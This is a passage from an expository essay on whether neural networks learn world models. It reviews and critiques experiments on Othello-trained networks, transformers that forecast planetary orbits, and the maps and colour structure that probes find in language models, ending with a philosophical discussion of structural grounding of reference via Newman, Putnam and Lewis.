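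R-IB is how often a copy gives the same answer for two lists that lead to the same board. D-IB is how often it gives different answers for two lists that lead to different boards. Even an ideal learner would give two different boards the same random label half the time, so the published scores use a scale on which 1 is ideal. On this scale, a network that always answered 0 would get an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, and one that tossed a coin for each list would get an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1.

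The table compares networks that had first learned to predict Othello moves with networks that started the new tasks from random weights.

| Network | R-IB, trained on Othello | R-IB, from scratch | D-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.632 | 0.228 | 0.797 | 0.990 |
| LSTM | 0.563 | 0.438 | 0.610 | 0.681 |
| Transformer | 0.703 | 0.708 | 0.624 | 0.843 |
| Mamba | 0.682 | 0.303 | 0.728 | 0.929 |
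| Mamba-2 | 0.653 | 0.468 | 0.694 | 0.896 |

All five trained networks predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time, yet none came close to 1 on both scores. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves, since two different boards can allow the same ones. They calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind of pair and 0.625 on the second, and the other four networks also scored lower on the first. A network that distinguished boards only by their legal moves would have scored 0 on the first kind, so the grouping is partial.

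In another test, networks were fine-tuned to output the whole board. Even when the output board had mistakes, its legal moves often matched those of the true board.

### Weighing the two kinds of evidence

Some of these scores are hard to interpret, although the results appear to contradict the earlier ones. A transformer that had never been trained on Othello scored as well on R-IB as the trained one and better on D-IB, so the scores can't be measuring knowledge of the board alone. The test positions also came from a narrow set of 210 openings, each ten moves long and all leading to the same final board. Vafa and colleagues chose these openings to stop a network from succeeding just by detecting which lists contained the same moves.

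D-IB also penalises a network for giving similar answers to similar boards, which is reasonable behaviour. Even a network that stores the 64 squares perfectly, as separate linear variables, will tend to do this after a few examples when boards differ by only one or two discs. With random labels, this counts as a failure to tell boards apart. Boards with the same legal moves probably also tend to be similar, and the published comparison doesn't report matching pairs for the number of squares that differ, so this similarity could account for some of the merging.

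The transfer results give more support to the idea that the network represents the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict which colour had more discs, which half of the board held more black discs, and whether black held more of the edge. The Othello-trained transformer was right 95.6%, 96.5% and 99.6% of the time, compared with 75.4%, 85.5% and 96.7% for one trained from scratch.

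They say that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these tasks, and they report correlations of up to 0.97, but without the signs. Recomputing the 0.97 from their tables shows that it is a positive correlation with the loss on the edge task, so the networks with higher scores did worse. Most of this correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose near-random answers gave it an almost perfect D-IB. The correlation is also positive among the five trained networks alone, though five is too few to conclude much.

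R-IB gives them a stronger case. A network that goes by the board should give the same answer for any two move lists that lead to the same board, however similar other boards are to it. For the transformer, R-IB fell from 0.862 with 10 examples to 0.578 with 500, while D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853. More examples helped it to tell different boards apart, but also led it to give different answers for identical boards. It must have been relying partly on something else, such as the order of the moves.

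The board may still have been present. A network can hold both the board and the moves, and a small data set may not settle which of them the new labels depend on. The RNN has to carry everything it needs from one move to the next in its hidden state. It could hardly predict legal moves 99.2% of the time if it had lost the differences between boards that allow the same moves now but different ones later. Yet it also merged such boards after fine-tuning.

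Later studies have repeated the probing results more often than they have tested the alternatives. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and found that the models had learned very similar board features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found linear representations of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Linear probes can also recover the pieces in chess, according to *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), and editing the representations of those pieces shifts the predicted moves. These studies make it very unlikely that the original result was an accident of one training run, but they add more evidence of the same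 kind.

Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that an Othello network used a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. Such a network may still have variables for the squares. It could assemble an accurate board from hundreds of local rules, each of which handles a few squares, without having any general procedure for updating the board. It would then be a poor guide to how Othello works in unusual positions.

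I think the network computes the board and uses it to choose legal moves, at least until the later part of the game. Vafa and colleagues give good reason to doubt that it will use the board for anything else by default. This matters to anyone who hopes to reuse a variable for a new purpose, like the engineers who moved the driving network into an ambulance.

The disagreement is hard to settle from published results, partly because the two sides used different networks and positions. A better experiment would take one network and pairs of boards that have the same legal moves now but different ones a few moves later. If linear probes can't tell such boards apart, the network has probably stored little more than the legal moves. If they can, the experimenter could edit the network's representation of one board into that of the other at every later step of the game. The immediate predictions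 should stay the same, and the later ones should change to match the new board.

One could then fine-tune the same network twice on labels that depend on the board, once updating all its weights and once training only a linear layer on the fixed board variables. If only the second method succeeded, that would show that the board was available and that ordinary fine-tuning had failed to use it. The labels should be simple functions of the squares, so that the test doesn't penalise a network for treating similar boards alike. The models released with *MetaOthello* (2026), some trained on one game and others on a mixture of games, would suit this test, since a board variable that still worked when the rules changed would be hard to explain as a summary of legal moves.

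## Planetary orbits: two sets of variables that predict the same paths

In Othello a network has one obvious thing to represent, the board, but for a planet orbiting a star it has two, the shape of the orbit and the force on the planet. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so one can forecast a planet's path by working out its ellipse and following it. Isaac Newton later explained the same path by a force that pulls the planet towards the sun and keeps changing its velocity. With one planet and one sun, both descriptions predict the same positions, so a network that forecasts orbits well could have variables for the ellipse, the force, both or neither.

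### Accurate positions, meaningless forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Each sequence listed the coordinates, but not the masses, of a star and up to ten planets, at intervals of one week in half the sequences and six months in the rest. The simulation included the star's pull on each planet but not the planets' pull on each other.

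The network predicted orbits well in new systems. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means that they account for all the variation in the positions. Planets don't move far in one step, so even a simple forecaster would have a high $R^2$. Going by the published errors, one that repeated each planet's last position would account for more than 99.8% of the variation around the planet's average position. But the network's mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than this forecaster's.

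The team then tested whether the network could easily learn to output forces. Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor, and many of the arrows didn't point at the sun. For comparison, they gave the true positions, velocities and masses to a very simple method, which looks up the two most similar labelled points. It predicted the forces well.

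In a second test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions.

| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
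| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The simple method with access to the true state led to Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. That seems too strong, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If no short formula fits that function, the search will return one that happens to fit the 1,000 points it was given. So while the formulas are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, they are weak evidence that the network contains five other laws.

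The comparison was also uneven, because the simple method received the masses. A light planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could hardly infer it from the coordinates. The team reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal their masses. Symbolic regression still found a wrong law, $F \propto m_1/e^r$.

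The result of the first test is harder to explain away, because the team had rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses. Predicting the direction of the force takes even less information. Gravity always pulls the planet straight towards the sun, so the direction depends only on where the two bodies are, not on how gravity weakens with distance. If a network gets the direction wrong, it is failing to use its information about position, and the error has little to do with whether it has learned Newton's law.

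Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did no better, although they had certainly encountered Newton's law in text. The team gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of those positions. The prompt described the planet and its sun but called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the models' answers for the remaining positions were poor.

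### Coordinates as unrelated words

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure, starting with how the network receives positions. The original experiment divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins. Each bin was a separate token that started training with its own random vector of 768 numbers. So the network began with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, just as an Othello network begins with no information that square A4 is next to A5.

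The network partly learned the bins' coordinates in training. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from its vector in the released network, and got an $R^2$ of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the predicted coordinates, the circle broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quadrant. They call this a "deal breaker", since a network that can't recover distances can't compute a force that depends on them.

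The word is too strong. The network predicted the next bin very accurately, so it must distinguish neighbouring bins somewhere between input and output, and later layers may hold a better map than the input vectors do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map might be stored nonlinearly. But a poor map at the input is consistent with the misdirected arrows, because fine-tuning on a few labels is unlikely to repair it.

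They also studied how such a map forms, using small transformers trained on points from sine waves. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the shortfall from a perfect map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

With ten times as many bins, the network therefore needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map. But the formula fails at larger scales. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives a shortfall of about one in ten million, whereas the released network's was 0.14. Liu and colleagues found that improvement slowed markedly as the data grew, and that using fewer bins helped more than anything else they tried.

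A different remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because the network feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. With the best noise level, it outperformed the best network using bins at every amount of data they tested.

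### Two positions or a hundred

Even with the coordinates repaired, whether the force was the quantity a probe could read best depended on how many past positions the network received. Liu and colleagues trained networks on single planets around a fixed sun and used linear probes to look for two groups of quantities. One group was the strength of the force and its two components. The other described the ellipse of the orbit: half the lengths of its long and short axes, and a vector that gives its direction and how stretched it is.

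| Past positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

These are the scores at the best layer for each quantity. A score of 0.9 leaves a typical error of about a third of the quantity's usual spread, while 0.999 leaves about 3%. Networks with intermediate numbers of positions scored between the two rows. As the number of positions grew, the ellipse became easier to read and the force became harder.

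A short derivation shows why two positions favour the force. Let $r_i$ be the planet's position at step $i$, $v$ its velocity, $a$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps. Over a short time,

$$r_{i+1} \approx r_i + v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^2, \qquad r_{i-1} \approx r_i - v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^2.$$

Adding the two equations removes the velocity and leaves

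$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + a\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms only extend the last step in a straight line, which a network can do with fixed weights. The rest is the acceleration times a constant. For a planet of fixed mass, acceleration is the force divided by a constant, so a network that receives two positions has little left to learn except the force.

In the units of Liu and colleagues, a step lasts 0.2 and the sun's pull at radius 1 produces an acceleration of 1. If a planet on a circular orbit of that radius is now at $(1, 0)$, it was at $(0.980, -0.199)$ one step ago. A straight line would take it to $(1.020, 0.199)$ in the next step, but it arrives at $(0.980, 0.199)$. The difference is 0.040 towards the sun, which matches the acceleration times the square of the step length, $1 \times 0.2^2$.

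The approximation holds only if the planet turns only slightly in one step. The tightest and most stretched orbits in the data come within 0.1 of the sun, where the acceleration is 100 and the last term would be 4, but the whole orbit is only 1 unit long. The two-position network must therefore compute something more complicated near the sun. The derivation explains why the force should be prominent, but not why a probe could read it so precisely across all the orbits.

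With 100 positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse, which averages out most of the noise. The straight-line part of the formula amplifies noise because it doubles one position and subtracts another. If each position has a random error of size $\sigma$, the result has an error of $\sqrt{5}\,\sigma$. At the noise level of 0.1 that worked best in training, this is about 0.22, more than five times the 0.04 that the network has to detect. The networks with longer histories did forecast more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to robustness to noise.

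Rounding to bins has a similar effect in the original experiment, where each bin is about 0.014 AU wide. In one week, the sun's pull shifts the Earth by about 0.015 AU, or about one bin, from a straight continuation of its last step. For Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the sun, the shift is 27 times smaller and disappears in the rounding. Six-month steps are worse still, since the Earth travels halfway around its orbit between observations. The network therefore had to use a long history, regardless of what it computed from that history.

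Two positions would also have been too few in the original data because the stars' masses varied, from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. A model can calculate how fast a planet is moving from two positions, but it needs a third to detect how the path bends and so how strongly the star pulls the planet. In the simplified data every sun had the same mass, so the planet's position alone determined the force. Liu (2026), in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, suggests encouraging some of a transformer's attention heads to work locally while others use a longer history. He doesn't recommend a hard limit on history in general, because some systems, such as those that generate video, have to stay consistent over long periods.

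### An ellipse is real too

The long axis of an orbit is a length in space, as real as the force, and a variable that tracks it closely over many orbits is well grounded by any of the tests in Section 1. *From Kepler to Newton* presents the choice as one between a curve-fitter and a physicist, but the long-context network is also grounded in real quantities. They differ from the ones the researchers had in mind, and they worked better for forecasting these orbits.

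The two sets are also translations of each other. At any moment four numbers fix the planet's future: two for its position and two for its velocity. Another four do the same job, namely the ellipse's size, shape and direction and the planet's place on it. In units where the sun's pull at distance 1 is 1, half the long axis, $s$, follows from the distance and the speed:

$$\frac{1}{s} = \frac{2}{|r|} - |v|^2.$$

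The planet in the example has a distance of 1 and a speed of 1, so $s$ is 1, as it should be for a circle of radius 1. Two successive positions give the speed approximately, so even the two-position network receives enough information to work out the ellipse. The 100-position network receives the current position, which determines the force. Since neither network lacked information, the probes showed which quantities each one had represented in a form that a weighted sum can read.

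The main weakness of this evidence is that probing doesn't show which quantities the networks use. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it finds only what a researcher already knows to look for. They report no interventions on the variables, although interventions should have different effects under the two methods. In the two-position network, adding 1 to the force variable should move the next predicted position by 0.04. In the long-context network, increasing the long-axis variable by 10% should enlarge the predicted path and slow the planet down, since Kepler's third law makes the time for one orbit proportional to $s^{3/2}$, which would grow by about 15%. If the path grew but the timing stayed the same, the variable would describe only the path's geometry and not the planet's motion along it.

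Probing untrained networks would also help, because they might score well too. The force here is a smooth function of the planet's position, and a layer with many random units can approximate such functions quite well. The two rows of the table would still differ, but the individual scores might look less impressive.

### When a third body arrives

The choice of variables matters once something disturbs the orbit. Suppose a second planet passes by and adds an acceleration of 0.1 to the first. The force method adds 0.1 to the acceleration and keeps using the same formula, while the ellipse method continues along the old ellipse. After ten steps, or 2 units of time, the planet will be about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 2^2 = 0.2$ away from where that ellipse puts it. One can still compute an ellipse for each moment, but it keeps changing, and the ellipse alone does not determine how.

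The two-position network has a force variable, but it learned the pull of one sun of fixed mass at a fixed place and has no input for a second planet. With a second planet present, it would presumably miss by about as much as the other network. Its advantage is that an engineer could repair it by computing the extra pull separately and adding it to the force variable, if the network does use that variable as a force. Liu and colleagues speculate that predicting situations far outside the training data requires variables for underlying mechanisms, but their experiments don't test this.

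None of this is a reason to prefer the force if the only goal is to predict where a planet will be next month in a system like those in training. But someone who plans to fire a rocket engine needs a model with a variable that can represent the engine's push.

### Networks with physics built in

Earlier systems did recover the textbook variables, because their designers had ruled out most of the alternatives. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) gave a network called SciNet simulated weekly observations of the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from Earth, covering Copernicus's lifetime. SciNet had to compress the first observation into two numbers and predict all later directions from them. At each step it could change the two numbers only by adding a learned constant to each.

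That restriction largely determines which variables SciNet learns. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to reverse course, so its direction doesn't change by a constant amount at each time step. The angles of Mars and Earth as seen from the sun do, because the simulation made both orbits circular. After training, SciNet's two numbers were combinations of these two angles, although it had received only observations from Earth.

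They were combinations of the two planets' angles, however, and the restriction can't separate them further. If the Earth's angle $\varphi_E$ and Mars's angle $\varphi_M$ each advance by a constant, then so does $p\,\varphi_E + q\,\varphi_M$ for any $p$ and $q$. This is the linear mixing described in Section 1. Real planets speed up as they approach the sun, so on real orbits the angles wouldn't advance steadily, and the same rule would lead to slightly different variables. A later system, in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), learned the rule of change as well as the variables. On the same simulated orbits, it also arrived at combinations of the two angles, and the rule it learned was that they change at constant speed.

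Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered the force from real data. They used 30 years of positions for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network computes an arrow for each pair of bodies from the distance and direction between them, and uses the same arrow reversed for the second body, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the arrows on each body and divides the sum by a number specific to that body. Training adjusts the arrows and the numbers until the results match the observed accelerations.

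Under Newton's second law, acceleration is force divided by mass, so the network's structure gives the arrows the role of forces and the numbers the role of masses. The team therefore didn't have to search the network's activations for a force. They ran symbolic regression on the arrows, using an earlier version of the software that produced the formulas in the table above. The software tested more than 100 million expressions and selected the one with the form of Newton's law of gravitation. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the team replaced the network's arrows with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%.

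Even here the data did not determine every variable. Doubling every mass and every force would give the same accelerations, so the team fixed the sun's mass at 1. The learned masses of Mercury and Venus were inaccurate because neither planet has a moon. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be measured only through its pull on something else. An inaccurate mass for Venus barely increases prediction error, so training does little to correct it.

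Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried to help an ordinary transformer without fixing so much in advance. They kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction, but made several additions. In one version, the network predicted each planet's movement relative to its star and also learned to predict how its own internal state would change as the planet moved. They then fine-tuned it on 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, which is 1 when the direction is right. Averaged over 16 orbits, the cosine was 0.544 for this version and 0.337 for the plain network. On orbits around a star of twice the mass, without further training, it was 0.413 for this version and 0.271 for the plain network.

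The improvement is consistent with coordinates being part of the problem, though it comes from a single pretrained network of each kind. It is also modest, because the arrow only has to point at the star and a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of 57 degrees.

Another addition trained the network to output the planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. The network didn't use this output when forecasting, but its own forecasts over 128 steps improved in all five training runs. The average squared error fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square AU. The benefit may not come entirely from the physics, because in two of the five runs, training on a control quantity that isn't constant along an orbit did at least as well.

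Keeping such a quantity steady doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. The change that made one of their networks hold angular momentum steadier also more than doubled its position error, and another network predicted positions better while its angular momentum drifted more. Liu (2026), in *Physics 2*, describes a simple version of this with a transformer trained on circular motion. The predicted object starts along the correct path, but in longer forecasts it jumps from place to place while staying close to the circle. A probe for the radius could score perfectly on that network even when the predicted positions are wrong.

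## Places and colours in text-trained models: does shared structure fix reference?

The networks that forecast orbits received positions as coordinates, but a language model trained on text receives only words. Its training text may contain "Paris" and "Marseille" millions of times, though few of those sentences mention a latitude. Even so, researchers have found a rough map of the world and a rough chart of the colours in the activations of such models. If a model's variables are related to each other in the same way as things in the world, perhaps that match determines which variable stands for which thing.

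### A map made from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran place names through the Llama-2 language models, recorded the activations at the end of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They trained similar probes to predict dates, such as the year a historical figure died. The table gives $R^2$ for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, on names not used to train the probes.

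| Names | How many | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Newspaper headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

However, the map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model stores only which country a place is in, a probe can learn the latitude of each country and add it whenever that country's variable is on. The probe then predicts that every place is in the middle of its country, and $R^2$ is high even though the model has no variable for latitude.

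To check, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error was 0.071 with the country included and 0.164 without it. Removing a New York borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from guessing. Removing a century of historical figures hardly changed it, from 0.115 to 0.119. The missing countries tended to land in the right direction from the centre of the data but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe must convert into ours. They admit that a hierarchy of yes-or-no variables for regions that cross borders could give the same result.

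They also intervened on single neurons. One neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates, and fixing it at different values changed the decade that the model gave for a song, a film and a book. For places, they only set neurons to zero and looked for the sentences that the model predicted worst. With one neuron off, it predicted "Europe" poorly after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". The evidence that the model uses these variables is therefore better for dates than for places. A matching test for places would change a city's variables to put it further north and check whether the model's answers about its climate and neighbours changed too.

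Much simpler methods also find maps in text. *Language, Environment, and Robotic Navigation* (2024) describes an early model based on word co-occurrence that reproduced a map of American cities. Gurnee and Tegmark note that the older studies covered a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They also cite Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, who found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. So a model can learn the layout of a region from text even if the region doesn't exist.

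### Colour words and how colours look

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) uses a data set in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. It places the 18 most common words in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look. It then tests whether colours that are close together in CIELAB also have similar activations in language models such as BERT.

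Their measure, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of comparisons on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 when the words appeared in plain sentences like "the skirt is red". Ignoring ties, BERT and the colour space therefore agreed about 62% of the time on which of two colour pairs was more alike, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was no longer significant after the team shuffled the colours. But fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, and plain co-occurrence counts reached 0.17.

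The results of a second test look much stronger, but its inputs included people's judgements of the colours as well as the model's word vectors. A linear map from these inputs to CIELAB explained most of the variation in the chips' colours, with a selectivity of 0.76 for BERT and between 0.70 and 0.72 for the co-occurrence counts. Each chip's input was an average of the word vectors, weighted by how many people had used each word for that chip. If 30 people called a chip blue and 21 called it purple, its input was 30 parts "blue" and 21 parts "purple". Even if random vectors replaced the model's 18 vectors, a linear map could recover these proportions and predict the colour from them. The control task can't detect this because shuffling the chips' colours also separates them from the names people gave them. A baseline with random word vectors would show how much of the 0.76 comes from BERT.

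Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, avoided this problem by giving every description its own vector. They used 953,522 colours that visitors to a website had named, such as "mathematically perfect purple" and "mysterious skyscape". The linear map scored about 0.40 with BERT when the description contained a colour word and 0.38 when it didn't, and the match got worse as descriptions became more subjective. Yet the same models were good at choosing the right comparative, such as "darker" or "lighter", to put between two descriptions. The models seem to have learned relations among colour descriptions that a linear map to colour space doesn't capture. They date from 2018 to 2020, so newer ones may do better.

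People who were born blind also learn about colours largely from language. Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which blind people had a striking grasp of which colours are similar. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite other studies in which blind and sighted people agreed on most dimensions of how animals look but differed on colour. Xie and Alanwar conclude that text contains the relations among concepts but not what the senses add to them.

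### Letting the match do the pointing

Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss the idea that such relations could ground a model's variables, which they call grounding from structure. The accounts in Section 2 tried to tie each variable to its own cause, and had trouble saying why the cause was a horse and not a horse-or-cow. The structural view ties all the variables to the world together. If $d_M(i,j)$ is the distance between variables $i$ and $j$ in the model, and $d_W$ is distance in the world, the right assignment $f$ of things to variables is the one that minimises

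$$\sum_{i,j} \big(d_M(i,j) - d_W(f(i), f(j))\big)^2.$$

The world data contains 39,585 places, with about 783 million distances between them. Swapping Paris and Lima on the model's map would change about 79,000 of these distances, and if the map is good, nearly all of those would become less accurate. The distances can therefore identify which variable represents Paris, without a label for the model or the person studying it.

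The view also explains how a model can be wrong. If a model puts a lake in the wrong country, the variable's other relations may still tie it to that lake, so the model has a false belief about the lake instead of a true one about something else. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend the related view that meaning comes from the relations among a system's internal states.

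The most direct test is to match two sets of variables without any examples of correct pairs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues did this with vectors for ten kinds of picture from a vision model and vectors for the ten names from a language model. Of the $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible pairings, the one that best matched the distances between picture vectors to the distances between name vectors was up to 100% correct. Their practical method for larger problems correctly labelled 51.1% of pictures from a standard ten-class set, compared with 10% for guessing.

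This success shows that pictures and text share enough structure to identify ten concepts. But it pairs one model's variables with another's, so it connects the text model's variables to the things themselves only if something already connects the vision model's variables to them.

### A colour circle that can turn

Matching by structure fails when the structure has symmetries. If six hues are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 1 apart, hues two steps apart are $\sqrt{3}$ apart, and opposites are 2 apart. The assignments of hues to words in the last three rows of the table all leave every distance unchanged.

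| Word | "red" | "yellow" | "green" | "cyan" | "blue" | "magenta" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | red | yellow | green | cyan | blue | magenta |
| Turned one step | yellow | green | cyan | blue | magenta | red |
| Reflected | red | magenta | blue | cyan | green | yellow |

There are 720 ways to assign six hues to six words. Comparing distances rules out all but 12 of them, six rotations and six reflections, and cannot choose among those.

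The mathematician Max Newman made a more general objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing, because any collection of things has any structure you like if it has enough members. In logic, a relation is just a set of pairs. Suppose a model has a variable for each of 100 cities, and a relation $R$ that holds between the variables of nearby cities. Take any 100 grains of sand, pair them with the variables by any one-to-one map $f$, and define

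$$R' = \{(f(a), f(b)) : (a,b) \in R\}.$$

The grains under $R'$ now have exactly the same structure as the variables under $R$. If every relation counts, the model matches the sand as well as it matches the cities, and whether such a match exists depends only on whether there are enough grains. Russell accepted this criticism.

Around 1980 the philosopher Hilary Putnam applied the same kind of argument to language. A small example has three names and one relation.

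| Expression | Usual reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Oslo" | Oslo | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Oslo |
| "is north of" | Oslo–Paris, Oslo–Rome, Paris–Rome | Paris–Rome, Paris–Oslo, Rome–Oslo |

"Oslo is north of Paris" is true on the usual reading because Oslo–Paris is on the list. It is still true on the permuted reading, where the sentence is about Paris and Rome, because Paris–Rome is on the new list. "Rome is north of Oslo" is false on both readings. The same method works for any number of names and relations, and for any permutation. A model that learns only which sentences are true therefore learns nothing that favours the usual reading.

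Putnam's argument is harder to answer than the one from the colour circle. Rotating the circle changes which colours the words refer to but leaves the distances between colours unchanged, so it works only if the structure is symmetrical. Putnam's permutation works for any structure because it reinterprets "is north of" along with the names. The reinterpreted relation undoes the permutation of the names, just as the second stage in Section 1 could undo any invertible change in the first.

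### Lopsided structures

One reply to the colour circle argument is that real structures are rarely so regular. Full-strength yellow on a screen is about 65 points lighter than full-strength blue on CIELAB's lightness scale. Turning the circle by one step would move yellow to green and blue to magenta, which differ by only about 27 points. The world's cities are arranged even less regularly, and no rotation or reflection of the map would place every city exactly where a city already is.

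This irregularity helps only to the extent that the model reproduces it. Abdou and colleagues found 62% agreement, and at that level many wrong assignments of the 18 colours might fit about as well as the right one. The blind matching of pictures and words is better evidence for the reply, at least for small sets of quite different things.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies on irregularity on a larger scale. An embedding is the vector a model produces for a whole text. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate one text model's embeddings into another's without any pairs known to come from the same text. Input adapters $A_1$ and $A_2$ map the two models' embeddings into a common space, a shared network $T$ processes them, and output adapters $B_1$ and $B_2$ convert the result into an embedding of either kind. A translation from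 the first model to the second is $B_2(T(A_1(x)))$. These networks are trained to recover the original embedding after translating it there and back, and to produce translations that a second network can't tell from genuine embeddings. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same purpose.

Translation without pairs can succeed only because real embeddings are uneven, with some regions crowded and others almost empty. If all six hues on the colour circle were equally common, a translation that turned the circle by one step would pass both requirements, since turning it back recovers the original and the turned points look just like genuine ones. The method's success is good evidence that text models share an irregular structure, but it doesn't count against Newman or Putnam, because their permutations apply to irregular structures too.

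### Relations that count

David Lewis replied to Putnam in the early 1980s that some relations are better candidates than others for what a word refers to. Relations such as being north of something mark real similarities and differences in the world, while the list that puts Rome "north" of Oslo does not. Lewis called the first kind natural, and held that the right interpretation of a language must assign natural properties and relations to its words as far as it can while making most of what people say true.

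Putnam had already objected that any such restriction is just more theory. If we add the sentence "our words refer to natural relations", a permutation can reinterpret "refer" and "natural" so that this sentence also comes out true. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to meet the condition itself, not just make a sentence about it true. That rules out the permutation but leaves open which relations are natural.

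The experiments depend on an answer to that question and can't establish one. Gurnee and Tegmark chose latitude and longitude before looking for a match, and Abdou and colleagues chose CIELAB. Fixing the relation in advance makes a match nontrivial, and shuffled colours did fail to match. Allowing only linear maps, the usual restriction from Section 1, has a similar effect.

But more than one natural relation may be available. CIELAB describes how colours look to people. A physicist may instead order light by wavelength, which puts red and violet at opposite ends even though they look fairly similar. A model whose colour words match CIELAB may have learned more about human colour vision than about light.

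### A few fixed points

If the relation is settled, fixing the referents of a few variables can fix the rest. Fixing "red" on the colour circle reduces the 12 assignments to two, the intended one and the reflection shown in the table. Fixing "yellow" as well leaves only the intended one. Fixing "cyan" instead of "yellow" would not help, because the reflection also leaves cyan in place.

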